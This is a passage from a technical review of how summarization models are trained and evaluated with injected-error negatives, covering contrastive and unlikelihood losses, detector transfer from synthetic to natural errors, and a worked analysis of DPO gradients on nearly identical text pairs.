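$$\max\Bigl\{\frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{t \in R}\bigl[\log p_\theta(y'_t \mid y'_{<t}, x) - \log p_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)\bigr] + \eta,\; 0\Bigr\}.$$

$R$ is the set of replaced positions, $y$ is the reference and $y'$ is the negative. The loss reaches zero once the correct words lead the wrong ones by an average margin of $\eta$. For the owl, $R$ would contain only the position of the place name, so training no longer lowers the probability of "owl" after "short-eared". On CNN/DailyMail, restricting the loss to replaced words raised the score on QAGS, another question-answering metric, from 71.57 to 73.22. Ordinary BART scored 70.15.

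With both losses, QAGS rose to 73.87. The share of relations in the summary that a program also found in the article rose from 41.94% to 49.72%. QuestEval barely moved, from 30.68 to 30.73. On XSum, QAGS rose from 13.19 to 13.48 and QuestEval from 15.57 to 16.86. ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap with the reference, fell by 3.2 points.

Liu and colleagues report no human ratings, and their case study shows why these would have been useful. They count "Marco Rubio is running for president" as an inconsistent summary of an article about his bid for the Republican nomination, though most readers would accept it.

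They also tested whether it matters which words the program replaces. With the output loss on CNN/DailyMail, the QAGS score was 70.72 for replacing random words, 72.17 for names, and 72.82 for the factual fragments. Random replacement produced only about a fifth of the gain. The content of the negatives hardly mattered in the in-batch result on the same dataset, but that result came from a loss on averaged representations. An output loss directly lowers the probability of the particular words it is given, so it should depend more on which words are chosen. QuestEval scores were again almost the same for all kinds of replacement.

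After training, the encoder also gave lower similarity scores to summaries with more replaced words, even though the replacements came from the article and increased the overlap with it. This is some evidence that it was not simply matching words. But it could have relied on broken wording, because heavily altered summaries also read badly and the test used the same kind of edit as the training.

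*FactPEGASUS* (Wan and Bansal, 2022) likewise compares the article with the reference and with copies of the reference in which entities have been swapped. It improved on earlier systems by a wide margin on XSum, but it also changed the pretraining and removed or replaced unsupported names in the references, so the gain can't be credited to the negatives alone. When Wan and Bansal fine-tuned on just a few examples without cleaning the references, the unsupported claims undid much of the benefit of the new pretraining. The quality of the correct examples may therefore matter at least as much as the quality of the negatives.

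### Teaching the model to write both kinds

Wang and colleagues trained BART to generate their fake-document negatives rather than penalizing it for them. They started each article with a marker for either faithful or unfaithful, and trained the model to write the reference after the first and the negative after the second. Both parts of the loss are ordinary cross-entropy, with the negatives weighted half as much as the references. At inference, the model always receives the faithful marker.

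The model learned to distinguish summaries marked faithful from those marked unfaithful. Switching to the unfaithful marker on XSum cut ROUGE-1, which measures single-word overlap with the reference, from 45.26 to 37.29. The drop shows that the summaries changed, but not that they became less true. The model may partly have learned to imitate the style of the system that wrote the negatives.

Three crowd workers judged each of 100 summaries per dataset. The number that most of them judged faithful rose from 64 to 68 on XSum and from 70 to 73 on GigaWord, but fell from 87 to 84 on WikiHow. Adding pairs of sentences labelled for whether the first implies the second brought the numbers to 70 on XSum, 74 on GigaWord and 88 on WikiHow. A method with no negatives, which drops the training examples that the model finds hardest to predict, did best on GigaWord with 76, though it copied more from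 the source.

These effects are small when counted in individual votes. On XSum, the ordinary model's summaries received 192 "faithful" votes out of 300, and the new model's received 194. On WikiHow, the numbers were 233 and 232.

Wang and colleagues also swapped the negatives used by their method and the contrastive method. On all three datasets, their own method scored slightly higher on QuestEval with fake-document negatives than with low-confidence summaries. Contrastive training scored slightly lower with fake-document negatives on two of the three. The differences were at most about 0.3 points. They suspect that contrastive training needs more negatives than their recipe produced, which was about 182,000 for XSum, compared with 401,000 low-confidence summaries.

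### Medical summaries

*FaMeSumm* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) applied the same contrastive loss to medicine, where specialists can judge the summaries. The texts were patients' health questions, radiology reports and Chinese doctor-patient conversations. To make negatives, rules swap or add medical terms, change numbers ("5 doses" becomes "6 doses") and, in Chinese, exchange "can" and "cannot". A reference counts as correct only if all its medical terms appear in the source. Otherwise it becomes a negative, and sentences copied from the source serve as correct examples. A second loss, which uses no negatives, raises the model's scores for the medical terms in the reference and the words around them.

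Three doctors rated 100 summaries of health questions from each system. By majority vote, they judged 71 of the summaries from ordinary PEGASUS faithful, and 76 of those from the full method. When the researchers accepted every reference as correct, the number was 73. GPT-3, a much larger model, produced only 60 faithful summaries, but it had trained on ten examples and the others on a thousand.

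Three other doctors rated the Chinese summaries. They judged 82 faithful from the ordinary model, 84 with the loss on medical terms alone, and 89 with the contrastive loss as well, so contrastive training seems to account for most of the gain. If a summary counts as faithful only when all three doctors say so, the numbers are 77, 81 and 83, and most of the gain comes from the medical-term loss, which uses no negatives. With 100 summaries per model, either loss could be responsible for most of the gain.

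Doctors agreed moderately on the health questions, with a Fleiss' kappa (another measure on which 1 is perfect) between 0.43 and 0.65, and somewhat more on the conversations. QuestEval's correlation with the doctors' verdicts on the health questions was only 0.07. The metric may work better on news, but this low correlation is another reason not to rely on differences of a few tenths of a point.

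### Later tests of the contrastive method

The studies broadly agree that training with negatives can reduce unfaithful content, at least a little. Each found so mainly for its own method, though, and researchers may tune their own method more carefully than the ones they compare it with. Two of them also had people rate summaries from Cao and Wang's method, which provides a more independent check. The numbers are faithful summaries out of 100, by majority vote:

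| Task | Tested by | Ordinary training | Cao and Wang's method | Testers' own method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSum | Wang and colleagues | 64 | 68 | 68 |
| GigaWord | Wang and colleagues | 70 | 73 | 73 |
| WikiHow | Wang and colleagues | 87 | 83 | 84 |
| Health questions | Zhang and colleagues | 71 | 70 | 76 |

In these tests, Cao and Wang's method raised the number of summaries judged faithful by four and three on the two news datasets and lowered it by four and one on the other two. Wang and colleagues point out that the method depends on names, which are scarce in how-to articles. Even on news, the method did not gain individual votes. Both models received 192 on XSum, and the count fell from 206 to 201 on GigaWord. The original ratings looked better partly because the judges compared summaries directly, which can reveal differences that don't appear in separate yes-or-no verdicts.

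Automatic re-tests were also mixed. Zeng, Yin and colleagues, in *Improving Consistency for Text Summarization with Energy Functions*, trained each model three times and averaged the results. On FEQA, a question-answering metric, the contrastive method lowered BART's score on XSum from 29.13 to 25.28 but raised it on CNN/DailyMail from 18.06 to 21.33. BART's XSum score on a separate metric, which measures agreement with world knowledge, rose from 68.38 to 83.87, so on that dataset the method appeared harmful on one metric and very helpful on the other.

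Dixit, Wang and Chen (2023), in *Improving Factuality of Abstractive Summarization without Sacrificing Summary Quality*, reported that their method raised FactCC scores from 24.33 to 24.54 on XSum with PEGASUS, and from 49.07 to 51.84 on CNN/DailyMail with BART. After they adjusted the scores for how much each model copied from the article, the method scored lower than ordinary training on both XSum (43.36 against 44.12) and CNN/DailyMail (39.77 against 42.14).

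## Do injected errors resemble the errors models make?

The gains from training on corrupted summaries may be small because summarizers rarely make the mistakes that the negatives contain. Name swaps and similar edits differ from *natural errors*, the ones a model makes in ordinary use, though newer methods produce errors closer to natural ones. Most of the evidence comes from detectors, which are verifiers trained to flag texts that their source does not support. If a detector catches injected errors but misses natural ones, it has learned to recognize features of the injected errors that natural ones lack.

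### High scores on edits, low scores on real summaries

Goyal and Durrett ran the main test on news summaries, using two methods to inject errors. The first was Kryściński and colleagues' set of swaps and negations. In the second, a paraphrasing model rewrote the reference summary, and Goyal and Durrett used its tenth-best version, assuming that any new information in it was false.

They trained three detectors on each kind of data, all based on ELECTRA, a small language model with 110 million parameters. One classifies the summary as a whole. The other two check every grammatical link between two words and reject the summary if any link fails. In the Bettisfield owl example, the link between "short-eared" and "owl" should pass, and the link between "found" and "Bettisfield" should fail.

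The scores below are balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on correct and on incorrect summaries, so guessing gives 50%:

| Training data | New examples of the same edits | Real CNN/DailyMail summaries | Real XSum summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swaps and negations | 94.3 to 96.4 | 72.3 to 76.7 | 50.9 to 53.6 |
| Low-ranked paraphrases | 91.2 to 97.9 | 64.4 to 72.1 | 51.6 to 54.2 |
| 2,000 human-labelled XSum summaries | – | 55.9 at best | 65.6 to 78.7 |

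The detectors learned to detect the edits almost perfectly, but they scored around 20 points or more lower on real CNN/DailyMail summaries and barely better than chance on XSum. Their scores on new edits did not predict this, rising steadily during training while accuracy on the human-labelled CNN/DailyMail summaries fluctuated.

On XSum, 2,000 human-labelled summaries helped far more than 40,000 or 50,000 edited ones. The best design scored 51.2% with swaps and 78.7% with human labels. Both versions used word-by-word labels, so the difference came from the examples, not the labels' level of detail.

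But the same labels were nearly useless on CNN/DailyMail, where the best score was 55.9%, far below the 76.7% from swaps. Injected errors can therefore be better training data than natural errors from a different kind of summary. Changing the summarizer mattered much less than changing the kind of summary. When Goyal and Durrett tested four older models trained on XSum, detectors that had seen no labelled summaries from the model under test scored 74.1% to 85.3%, about the same as detectors that had.

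Mislabeled training references may also explain part of the collapse on XSum. Both recipes treat the XSum references as correct, although most contain unsupported material. The test uses Maynez and colleagues' annotations and counts a summary as incorrect if even one word lacks support. A detector that had learned its training labels perfectly would therefore accept unsupported background details that the test counts as errors. Goyal and Durrett's scores do not separate the effect of these labels from that of the difference in error types.

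### The mistakes summarizers make

Goyal and Durrett also sorted the errors by which part of the sentence is wrong. Their example is an article about Apple offering refunds to Australian customers who felt misled about the new iPad's 4G. The article quotes an Apple lawyer, Paul Anastassiou, and mentions the network operator Telstra.

| What is wrong | Intrinsic | Extrinsic |
|---|---|---|
| Entity | Merges two names into "Paul Telstra" | Adds a name from outside the article |
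| Event | Has the lawyer, not Apple, deny making a claim | Has someone hold a press conference |
| Other noun phrase | Attaches a description from elsewhere in the article | Invents a description |

A fourth category covers broken grammar, repeated words and the like.

In 100 XSum summaries by BART, 60% of the errors were extrinsic. Most of the rest came from combining distant parts of the article. On CNN/DailyMail, only 14% of the summaries in a labelled set contained errors, and most of these were intrinsic errors about events. One summary put two boys from Delaware in critical condition "at the U.S. Virgin Islands", when they were in hospital after a trip there. The names are all correct, but the summarizer dropped the words that connected them when it shortened the sentence, an error that swapping names does not reproduce.

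Cao and Wang reached a different result for CNN/DailyMail. Extrinsic errors were the more common kind there, as they were on XSum. Two annotators labelled 600 summaries, 150 from each model (BART and PEGASUS) on each dataset. On XSum, 44.0% of the PEGASUS summaries contained an extrinsic error, a smaller share than for BART.

Differences in annotators' judgment may explain some of the disagreement. Cao and Wang's annotators had a Fleiss' kappa of only 0.35 on XSum and 0.45 on CNN/DailyMail. When Goyal and Durrett both labelled the same 50 summaries, they agreed on which words were wrong 74% of the time. The age of the models doesn't explain the disagreement, because Goyal and Durrett observed that extrinsic errors on CNN/DailyMail were even rarer in newer systems such as PEGASUS. So it isn't clear what mix of errors a recipe for CNN/DailyMail should reproduce.

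Cao and Wang's annotations give some support to entity swaps, since over 55% of the intrinsic errors contained a name. They also suggest that natural extrinsic errors tend to occur where the model is unsure. When BART wrote "Manchester City" without support, it gave the first token of the name a probability of 0.10. When it correctly supplied "Wayne" as Wayne Rooney's first name from memory, the probability was 0.92. A swapping program, by contrast, changes every name in turn, including those the model would hardly ever get wrong.

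### Subtler errors in larger models

BART and PEGASUS are very old. Larger models still make errors, but many of these don't involve a wrong name. *TofuEval* (2024), which covers summaries of dialogues, found at least one factual inconsistency in roughly 40–50% of the summaries from every model tested except GPT-3.5-Turbo. *Mycelium* (Belikova and Rykov, 2026), a study of how researchers measure hallucination, lists the error types in that benchmark, which include faulty reasoning, opinion stated as fact, wrong tense or modality, and a "nuanced meaning shift".

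Suppose the owl article said that the bird "could" return to the wild in spring and that it had put on weight since the RSPCA took it in. A summary saying that it *will* return would get the modality wrong, and one saying that it put on weight *because of* the RSPCA would add a cause the article didn't give. Every name and date in both summaries would still match the article.

Even recent models have trouble detecting some of these errors. *DIAL-SUMMER* (2026) used several language models to judge dialogue summaries. GPT-5 did reasonably well overall, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did well on some error types, such as words credited to the wrong speaker. But all the judges struggled with "changed meaning" errors. The researchers suspect that the models tolerate more change than the annotators, who were fairly strict.

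For *FaithBench*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2024) had experts label 660 summaries by ten models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The best detector reached a balanced accuracy of only 58%, but Bao and colleagues had deliberately picked passages on which popular detectors disagreed, so the low score is not strong evidence that detectors cannot cope with modern errors. It is also little evidence about injected errors in particular, because GPT-4o, prompted without examples, scored 56%, and a detector trained on labelled model-written summaries scored 54%. A later method reached a balanced accuracy of 71.9% on the same summaries, according to *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025).

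Injected errors are no longer limited to name swaps. In one example, Bai and colleagues change a sentence saying that film revenue in 2023 "should still reach" nine billion dollars to say that it "reached" that figure, a modality error much like the one about the owl's return. Other edits reverse a logical connection or change the time or place of an event. The poor results from 2021 may therefore not apply to these errors, though they may still differ from errors in real output in where and how often each type occurs.

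### When detectors transfer well

Belikova and Rykov sort benchmarks by the origin of their errors. Natural benchmarks consist of ordinary model output that is labeled afterwards, while synthetic ones contain errors created on purpose. In semi-natural benchmarks, the model makes the error itself, but under conditions chosen to provoke it. For example, researchers could delete the sentence in a passage that says where an owl was, then ask the model where it was. Belikova and Rykov warn that results on synthetic benchmarks may not carry over to natural errors, because synthetic benchmarks may contain traces of how they were made. They did not measure the drop in performance, but several other studies did.

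Gekhman, Herzig and colleagues (2023), in *TrueTeacher*, compared training data for a much larger detector, based on the 11-billion-parameter model T5-11B. Each set had 100,000 examples made from CNN/DailyMail articles. Four sets contained edited texts, and the fifth contained model-written summaries that a very large language model had labelled. As a baseline, they trained the detector only on ANLI, a general collection of sentence pairs labelled for whether one implies the other. The scores are ROC AUC, the chance (in per cent) that the detector ranks a random correct summary above a random incorrect one:

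| Training data | CNN/DailyMail tests | XSum tests |
|---|---|---|
| Kryściński and colleagues' rules | 81.2 | 65.1 |
| FactEdit (gaps filled by a model) | 80.7 | 66.2 |
| *FALSESUM* | 87.2 | 69.7 |
| DocNLI (replaced words and names) | 81.7 | 81.1 |
| Labelled model-written summaries | 86.2 | 85.7 |
| ANLI only | 81.1 | 85.0 |

On CNN/DailyMail, the injected errors from *FALSESUM* were as useful as natural ones. They fell far behind only on XSum, where the detector did better when its training data included no summaries than when it included any of the edited sets. The main problem in this comparison is transfer to a different kind of summary.

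The advantage of model-written summaries on XSum probably overstates the benefit of natural errors. The models that wrote them had learned to summarize from XSum, so their summaries of CNN/DailyMail articles presumably had the short, loose style of the XSum tests. The summaries' labels also came from a 540-billion-parameter model that scored 84.9 across the tests by itself, so part of the advantage may come from this teacher rather than from natural errors.

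CH-Wang, Van Durme and colleagues (2023), in *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?*, trained probes, small classifiers that read a language model's internal states. They tested the probes on natural errors by Llama 2 in three tasks. The scores are F1, which combines the share of errors found with the share of alarms that are right:

| Task | Trained on natural errors | Trained on injected errors | Random guessing |
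|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.43 |
| Replies in a conversation | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.79 |
| Restaurant descriptions | 0.90 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

The last column matters because most of the replies and over half of the restaurant descriptions contained errors, and guessing gets a high F1 on such data. The probe trained on injected errors did slightly better than guessing on conversations and no better on restaurant descriptions. When tested on injected errors, the three probes scored 0.86, 0.95 and 0.99. The news task had fewer injected than natural training examples, but CH-Wang and colleagues generated enough injected examples to match in the other two tasks.

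Transfer in the opposite direction was uneven. Probes trained on natural errors reached 0.90 and 0.94 on injected ones in the last two tasks, but only 0.17 on news, where people had made the errors by editing reference summaries. *Grounding Probes* (2026) found a milder version of this pattern with newer probes. Trained on natural errors in answers based on retrieved documents, these probes reached an AUC of 0.84 to 0.94 on the constructed errors in a question-answering test, but did worse on those in dialogue and summaries.

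The best result for injected errors comes from Chang, Tomanek and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Hallucination and Coverage Errors in Retrieval Augmented Generation for Controversial Topics*. In their task, a chatbot receives arguments for and against something, such as legal abortion, and must present all of them and no others. To create an error, they took a correct response and deleted one of its arguments from the source, leaving the response as the chatbot had written it. The response then contained an argument that the source lacked.

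A classifier trained on 503 examples, none with a natural error, detected natural hallucinations with an AUC of 95.3%, compared with 99.8% for injected ones. Adding 70 examples with natural errors lowered the AUC on natural hallucinations to 92.0%. Injected errors were evidently enough for this task, but the task was fairly easy. Each hallucination was a whole extra argument, and counting shared words scored 84.0%. On a mixed group of less clear-cut errors, including small changes such as "consensus" becoming "unanimity", the classifier's score fell to 85.1%.

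Altering the source instead of the response leaves no awkward wording to reveal the error. This cannot fully explain the good transfer, because CH-Wang and colleagues also altered the source for conversations and restaurants. But their injected examples used human-written responses, while the natural errors were in text by Llama 2. In Chang and colleagues' data, the same chatbot wrote both. This may be why their classifier transferred better from injected to natural errors than CH-Wang and colleagues' probe, although it was also a far larger model.

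### The case for injecting errors anyway

A system that works well produces few errors to learn from. Jing, Billa and Godbout (2024), in *On A Scale From 1 to 5*, wanted to test detectors on text from the travel company Expedia but had too few real hallucinations, so they asked GPT-4o to create some. It changed a booking charge of 1,078.84 Canadian dollars to 899.50, which is a plausible mistake. It also added that the original charge was roughly the price of a new iPhone 14, which a summarizer of customer-service calls would be unlikely to say. Small detectors improved after training on such errors, but the test errors were also injected, so the improvement may not extend to real ones.

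Lin, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *HalluPeer*, tested on real errors in reviews of scientific papers. Experts checked 1,161 reviews and found only 20 false or unsupported claims about the paper under review. A detector trained only on injected errors caught all 20, but it also wrongly flagged 22.1% of the rest, about 250 false alarms, or more than twelve for each real error. That could be acceptable if a person checks every alarm. Human reviewers made these errors, so the result doesn't show that the detector would also work on errors made by models.

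Natural errors are also hard to label, even when there are plenty of them. Two people who marked errors in the same texts for *Real-World Summarization* (2025) agreed poorly. Their markings had an F1 against each other of 0.20 when both the words and the error type had to match, and 0.34 when the words only had to overlap. Bao and colleagues' annotators, most of them experts in the field, sometimes agreed no better than chance until they discussed their differences. When researchers inject an error, they at least know what changed and where.

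Labels can also go out of date as models improve. Goyal and Durrett's test across four summarizers suggests that this is less of a problem than it sounds if the task and summary style stay the same. But those four summarizers were similar, and labels from them might be little help in finding shifts of meaning in a current model's summaries. Injection is easy enough to repeat whenever the errors change, but someone has to study real output first to know what to inject.

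### From detectors to generators

There is good evidence that detectors trained on injected errors often transfer poorly, especially to a new kind of text. This only partly supports the separate claim that training a summarizer against injected errors must fail too, although researchers sometimes treat it as evidence for that claim.

There is good reason to expect some connection, because losses such as DPO reward a model for separating the chosen text from the rejected one, much as a detector does. If the rejected texts contain only swapped names, the model can succeed without learning anything about invented causes or missing words. Similarly, nothing in the Bettisfield example directly discourages the model from inventing a place that the article never mentions.

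But a generator only has to make fewer errors of its own, whereas a detector must judge any text it receives, including errors unlike any in its training data. The generator may improve without being able to recognize errors. Training could make it rely more on the article or be more cautious in general, and either change could prevent errors that were absent from the negatives. The generator also learns from correct summaries during the same training.

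The experiments on summarizers tested transfer directly, since they scored the summaries the trained models wrote rather than the models' ability to spot edits. The small gains after training on injected errors show that some transfer occurred, though more realistic errors might have improved it.

Goyal and Durrett used their best detector, trained on human labels, to find unsupported words in the XSum references, and then left those words out of BART's training loss. For 50 articles, the share of human judgments rating a summary factual rose from 37.4% to 46.5%. This shows that a detector trained on natural errors can improve a generator. But they did not try the same thing with a detector trained on injected errors, and the method doesn't use negatives, so the experiment doesn't settle whether injected errors resemble the errors models make.

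A weak detector harms the generator's training when the detector chooses the training data. If a verifier trained on swaps sorts a model's own summaries into chosen and rejected with 51% to 54% accuracy, its labels are close to random. The generator can learn almost nothing from them, however good the summaries are.

When injected errors serve directly as negatives, the test in *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Large Language Models Through News Summarization* (Tam, Mascarenhas and colleagues, 2022) could measure whether training on them also makes a model less inclined toward natural errors. The test gives a language model an article with two summaries, a human-written one that people have checked and a model-written one that people have found to contain an error. The score is the share of articles for which the model rates the correct summary higher. Researchers would run the test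 before and after training and compare the scores.

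## What does DPO learn from a response with injected errors?

Two experiments from 2026 used DPO with injected errors to train models much newer than BART and PEGASUS. DPO only compares the two texts in a pair, so what the model can learn depends on where they differ. The gradient of the loss, which sets the direction of each training step, shows this clearly for a pair that differs in a single name.

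### The gradient for two nearly identical texts

Let $d = \Delta(y_w) - \Delta(y_l)$, the amount by which training has widened the gap in log-probability between the chosen and the rejected text. The loss for one pair is then $-\log \sigma(\beta d)$. The derivative of $-\log \sigma(z)$ is $-\sigma(-z)$, and the frozen reference model contributes no gradient, so each step moves the parameters in the direction

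$$-\nabla_\theta\, \ell_{\text{DPO}} = \beta\,\sigma(-\beta d)\,\bigl[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\bigr].$$

The bracketed term pushes the model toward the chosen text and away from the rejected one. The factor $\sigma(-\beta d)$ is a weight between 0 and 1 that sets how strongly the pair affects the update.

The log-probability of a text is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so we can compare the owl pair word by word. The first seven words, up to "found emaciated in", are the same in both sentences and follow the same context, so their gradients cancel exactly. Unlike the unlikelihood penalty, DPO therefore does not directly raise or lower the probability of shared words such as "owl".

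The signal starts at the eighth word. At this position, the model gives every token a score and converts the scores into probabilities. If we treat each name as one token, the bracket raises the score of "Flintshire", lowers the score of "Bettisfield" by the same amount, and leaves all other scores unchanged. If the model starts with a probability of 0.5 for Flintshire, 0.2 for Bettisfield and 0.3 for everything else, raising the first score by 1 and lowering the second by 1 changes the probabilities to 0.78, 0.04 and 0.17. As under cross-entropy, the true alternative "north Wales" loses probability too. The pair compares only two names, so it gives no information about any other.

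After the edit, the two responses have the same words again, but in different contexts. Training makes "is now recuperating well" a little more likely after Flintshire and a little less likely after Bettisfield. The place hardly affects how the sentence continues, so the two gradients should mostly cancel here too.

### How the weight shrinks

Let $R = e^d$ be the factor by which training has raised the odds of the chosen text over the rejected one. In the example above, the odds rose from 2.5 to about 18.5, so $R$ is 7.4. The weight can then be written as

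$$\sigma(-\beta d) = \frac{1}{1 + R^{\beta}}.$$

| Odds multiplied by | Weight at β = 0.1 | Weight at β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (start of training) | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.44 | 0.24 |
| 100 | 0.39 | 0.09 |
| 10,000 | 0.28 | 0.01 |

With the larger β, a pair has almost no further effect once training has widened the gap between its two responses enough. The weight depends only on how much that gap has changed since training began. A pair that the reference model already separates by a million to one therefore starts with a weight of 0.5, the same as a pair it ranks wrongly, even though the initial gap is a natural measure of how hard the negative is.

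All the words in a pair share this one weight, which is a problem when the rejected text differs in more than the false name. Suppose someone has also reworded the rejected text throughout. If training raises the odds by 10% at each of 100 positions, $R$ is about 13,800, and at β = 0.5 the weight is below 0.01. The model could reach that point by learning the style of the rejected texts, and training would then barely correct the false name any further.

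### How both texts can become less likely

The loss depends only on the gap, so it can fall while both texts become less likely. If a training step halves the probability of the seven words that begin both owl sentences, each sentence becomes half as likely, but the change cancels out of the gap and the loss stays the same.

The chosen name itself can also lose ground. A language model computes its scores by comparing an internal state $h$ with a vector $w_v$ for each token $v$, so that the score is $w_v \cdot h$. A step on the owl pair moves $h$ in the direction $w_{\text{Flintshire}} - w_{\text{Bettisfield}}$, which changes the score of every token by an amount proportional to

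$$w_v \cdot (w_{\text{Flintshire}} - w_{\text{Bettisfield}}).$$

In a toy case with two dimensions, the vectors are (2, 1) for Flintshire, (2, 0) for Bettisfield and (0, 3) for Cheshire. The Flintshire vector minus the Bettisfield vector is (0, 1), and a step of size one in that direction raises the three scores by 1, 0 and 3. If the probabilities were 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3, they become 0.18, 0.03 and 0.79. The ratio of Flintshire's probability to Bettisfield's rises from 2.5 to 6.8. With β = 0.1, the loss drops from 0.69 to 0.64, even though the most likely name is now Cheshire, which is also wrong.

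Real models have thousands of dimensions and train on many pairs that push the weights in different directions, so this is only a possibility. It seems most likely when the two names have similar vectors, as they tend to when one Welsh place is carefully swapped for another. Tracking the probability of the chosen texts during training would reveal the problem, and adding an ordinary cross-entropy loss on those texts would counteract it.

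### Injected errors in small summarizers

*TrueBrief*, from researchers at the bank JPMorgan, tests DPO on summaries with injected errors. The models are four sizes of Qwen2.5, from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The chosen response is the reference summary. To make the rejected one, a program works in two steps:

1. A tagger finds the names in the reference, and a language model gives "a close but different value" for each. The program puts these false values into the summary.
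2. Llama-3.1-8B paraphrases one or more sentences of the result and adds unsupported details.

Under the paraphrase prompt, the model must preserve the original meaning and may "enhance the sentence with relevant details or insights". The prompt contains no request for false information, so some of the additions may well agree with the article. Whether or not the additions are true, only the rejected summaries contain sentences in Llama's style.

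The researchers set β to 0.5 after trying seven values from 0.2 to 0.8 on the 1.5B model. The results differed little across these values and showed no clear pattern. They trained small add-on matrices instead of all the model's parameters, made ten passes over the data, and kept the version with the best faithfulness score on validation data.

That score is the fraction of a summary's claims that the article supports, where GPT-4o extracts and checks the claims. To validate it, the researchers scored summaries from RAGTruth, a collection of model-written texts in which people have marked the hallucinations. The 651 summaries without hallucinations averaged 0.97 and the 185 with hallucinations averaged 0.81, so the score tracks human judgment.

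The main comparison is with supervised fine-tuning, the ordinary training on correct examples that uses no negatives:

| Model size | Before training | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| 1.5B | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| 3B | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| 7B | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

DPO did better than supervised fine-tuning on the smallest model (0.5B), barely better at 1.5B, and no better on the two larger models. Even the lead at 0.5B is uncertain. In the fuller results in the appendix, supervised fine-tuning scores 0.75 and DPO scores 0.77, with a standard deviation of 0.04 for DPO. At 1.5B the lead is 0.02, and the standard deviations are 0.03 and 0.02.

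The small models did not improve by leaving out content. GPT-4o also rated completeness from 1 to 5. At 0.5B, the DPO model scored 2.66, compared with 2.54 for supervised fine-tuning and 2.57 before training. At 3B, DPO scored lower than supervised fine-tuning, at 3.43 compared with 3.52.

The 7B model's results are weak evidence about whether injected errors can help a larger model, because its score had almost no room to rise. It scored 0.95 before any training, and summaries that people had certified as free of hallucinations averaged 0.97. A harder set of articles might have revealed a difference between the two methods, or it might have shown that a 7B model's remaining mistakes are mostly unrelated to swapped names.

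### Which injected errors helped

An ablation with the 0.5B model varied the rejected summaries. "Light" additions affect one sentence, and "heavy" additions affect at least half of them.

| Errors in the rejected summaries | Faithfulness |
|---|---|
| None | 0.73 |
| Changed names | 0.71 |
| Changed names and light additions | 0.77 |
| Changed names and heavy additions | 0.71 |
| All three | 0.74 |

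Changing only the names comes closest to the owl pair, and it did not help. The score was 0.02 lower than without any errors, a difference that means little given the spread between runs. The score improved when the rejected summary also contained a paraphrased sentence with extra details. This is consistent with the gradient, because a pair with one changed name teaches a single comparison that may never come up again, while the model can unlearn a habit of adding details across all articles.

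The ablation has no run with light additions and unchanged names, so the name changes may have contributed nothing to the best result, or the two kinds of error may only work together.

The researchers think the model does poorly with heavy additions because it learns the style of the chosen text instead of its faithfulness. The shared weight may explain why. When Llama has rewritten most of the summary, small differences in style add up over many words, the gap widens quickly, and at β = 0.5 the pair soon has little effect on training.

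The model trained on light additions probably learned some style as well. Its word overlap with the references (ROUGE-1) rose from 0.40 to 0.44, the same increase as with supervised fine-tuning. Training on pairs that differed only in a few names would have done little to bring its wording closer to the references.

Using several negatives per article did not help either. The researchers gave each reference three rejected versions, in which Llama had paraphrased one sentence, half the sentences, or all of them. They tried averaging the three in the loss, comparing the reference with all three at once, and pairing the reference with each one separately. At 0.5B these variants scored 0.73 or 0.74. The researchers conclude that "less is more", but two of the three negatives were heavily paraphrased, a kind that had done badly on its own. Three lightly paraphrased negatives might have been a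 fairer test.

### Whether the trained model could spot errors

The same project also tested whether a model's internal states reveal hallucinations in summaries written by other models. A simple classifier used the probability of each token at each layer and how much attention the model gave to the article compared with its own output. On RAGTruth, the classifier's F1 for the 0.5B model rose from 0.39 before preference training to 0.44 after it. For the 1.5B and 3B models, it rose by only 0.01 and 0.02.

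These detectors are weak. About 22% of the summaries in the researchers' sample contained hallucinations, so flagging every summary would give an F1 of about 0.36. At 0.5B, the improvement came from catching 75% of the errors instead of 45%, while the share of flags that were correct fell from 34% to 31%. If DPO had taught the model to compare claims with the article, the improvement would probably have been larger, although a classifier this simple might miss such an ability.

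### Correcting preference pairs that reward false answers

*Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) applies injected errors to general questions instead of summaries, so it studies factuality. It starts from a problem with ordinary preference data. When a model is asked for the capital of Australia, a judge may prefer a confident answer that describes Sydney over a plain "Canberra", and DPO then makes the false answer more likely.

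F-DPO starts with about 80,000 preference pairs from the public Skywork dataset. GPT-4o-mini labels each response as factual or hallucinated, and is told to count vague or unverifiable statements as hallucinations. A language model also rewrites some correct answers to include two or three subtle errors while staying "fluent, confident, and plausible". After balancing, 45,000 pairs remain. In 20,000 the chosen response is factual and the rejected one is not, in 15,000 both are factual, and in 10,000 neither is. The rejected responses in the 20,000 pairs include both injected errors and ordinary responses that GPT-4o-mini labeled hallucinated, so the results don't isolate the effect of injection.

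F-DPO makes two changes to standard DPO. *Label flipping* swaps the two responses whenever the chosen one is hallucinated and the rejected one is factual. The *margin* changes the loss for a pair to

$$-\log \sigma\bigl(\beta\,[d - \lambda\,\Delta h]\bigr),$$

where $\Delta h$ is 1 if only the rejected response is hallucinated and 0 otherwise. The main experiments use $\lambda = 100$.

For pairs with one factual response, the margin changes the weight in the gradient to $\sigma(\beta[\lambda - d])$. TRL, the training library that Chaduvula and colleagues used, has a default β of 0.1, which gives a starting weight of $\sigma(10)$, or 0.99995, compared with 0.5 in standard DPO. After the odds have grown by a factor of 10,000, the weight is still 0.9999, whereas in standard DPO it would be 0.28. Training would have to multiply the odds by $e^{100}$, or about $2.7 \times 10^{43}$, for the weight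 to fall to 0.5. The exact β hardly matters, because any value above 0.05 gives a starting weight over 0.99.

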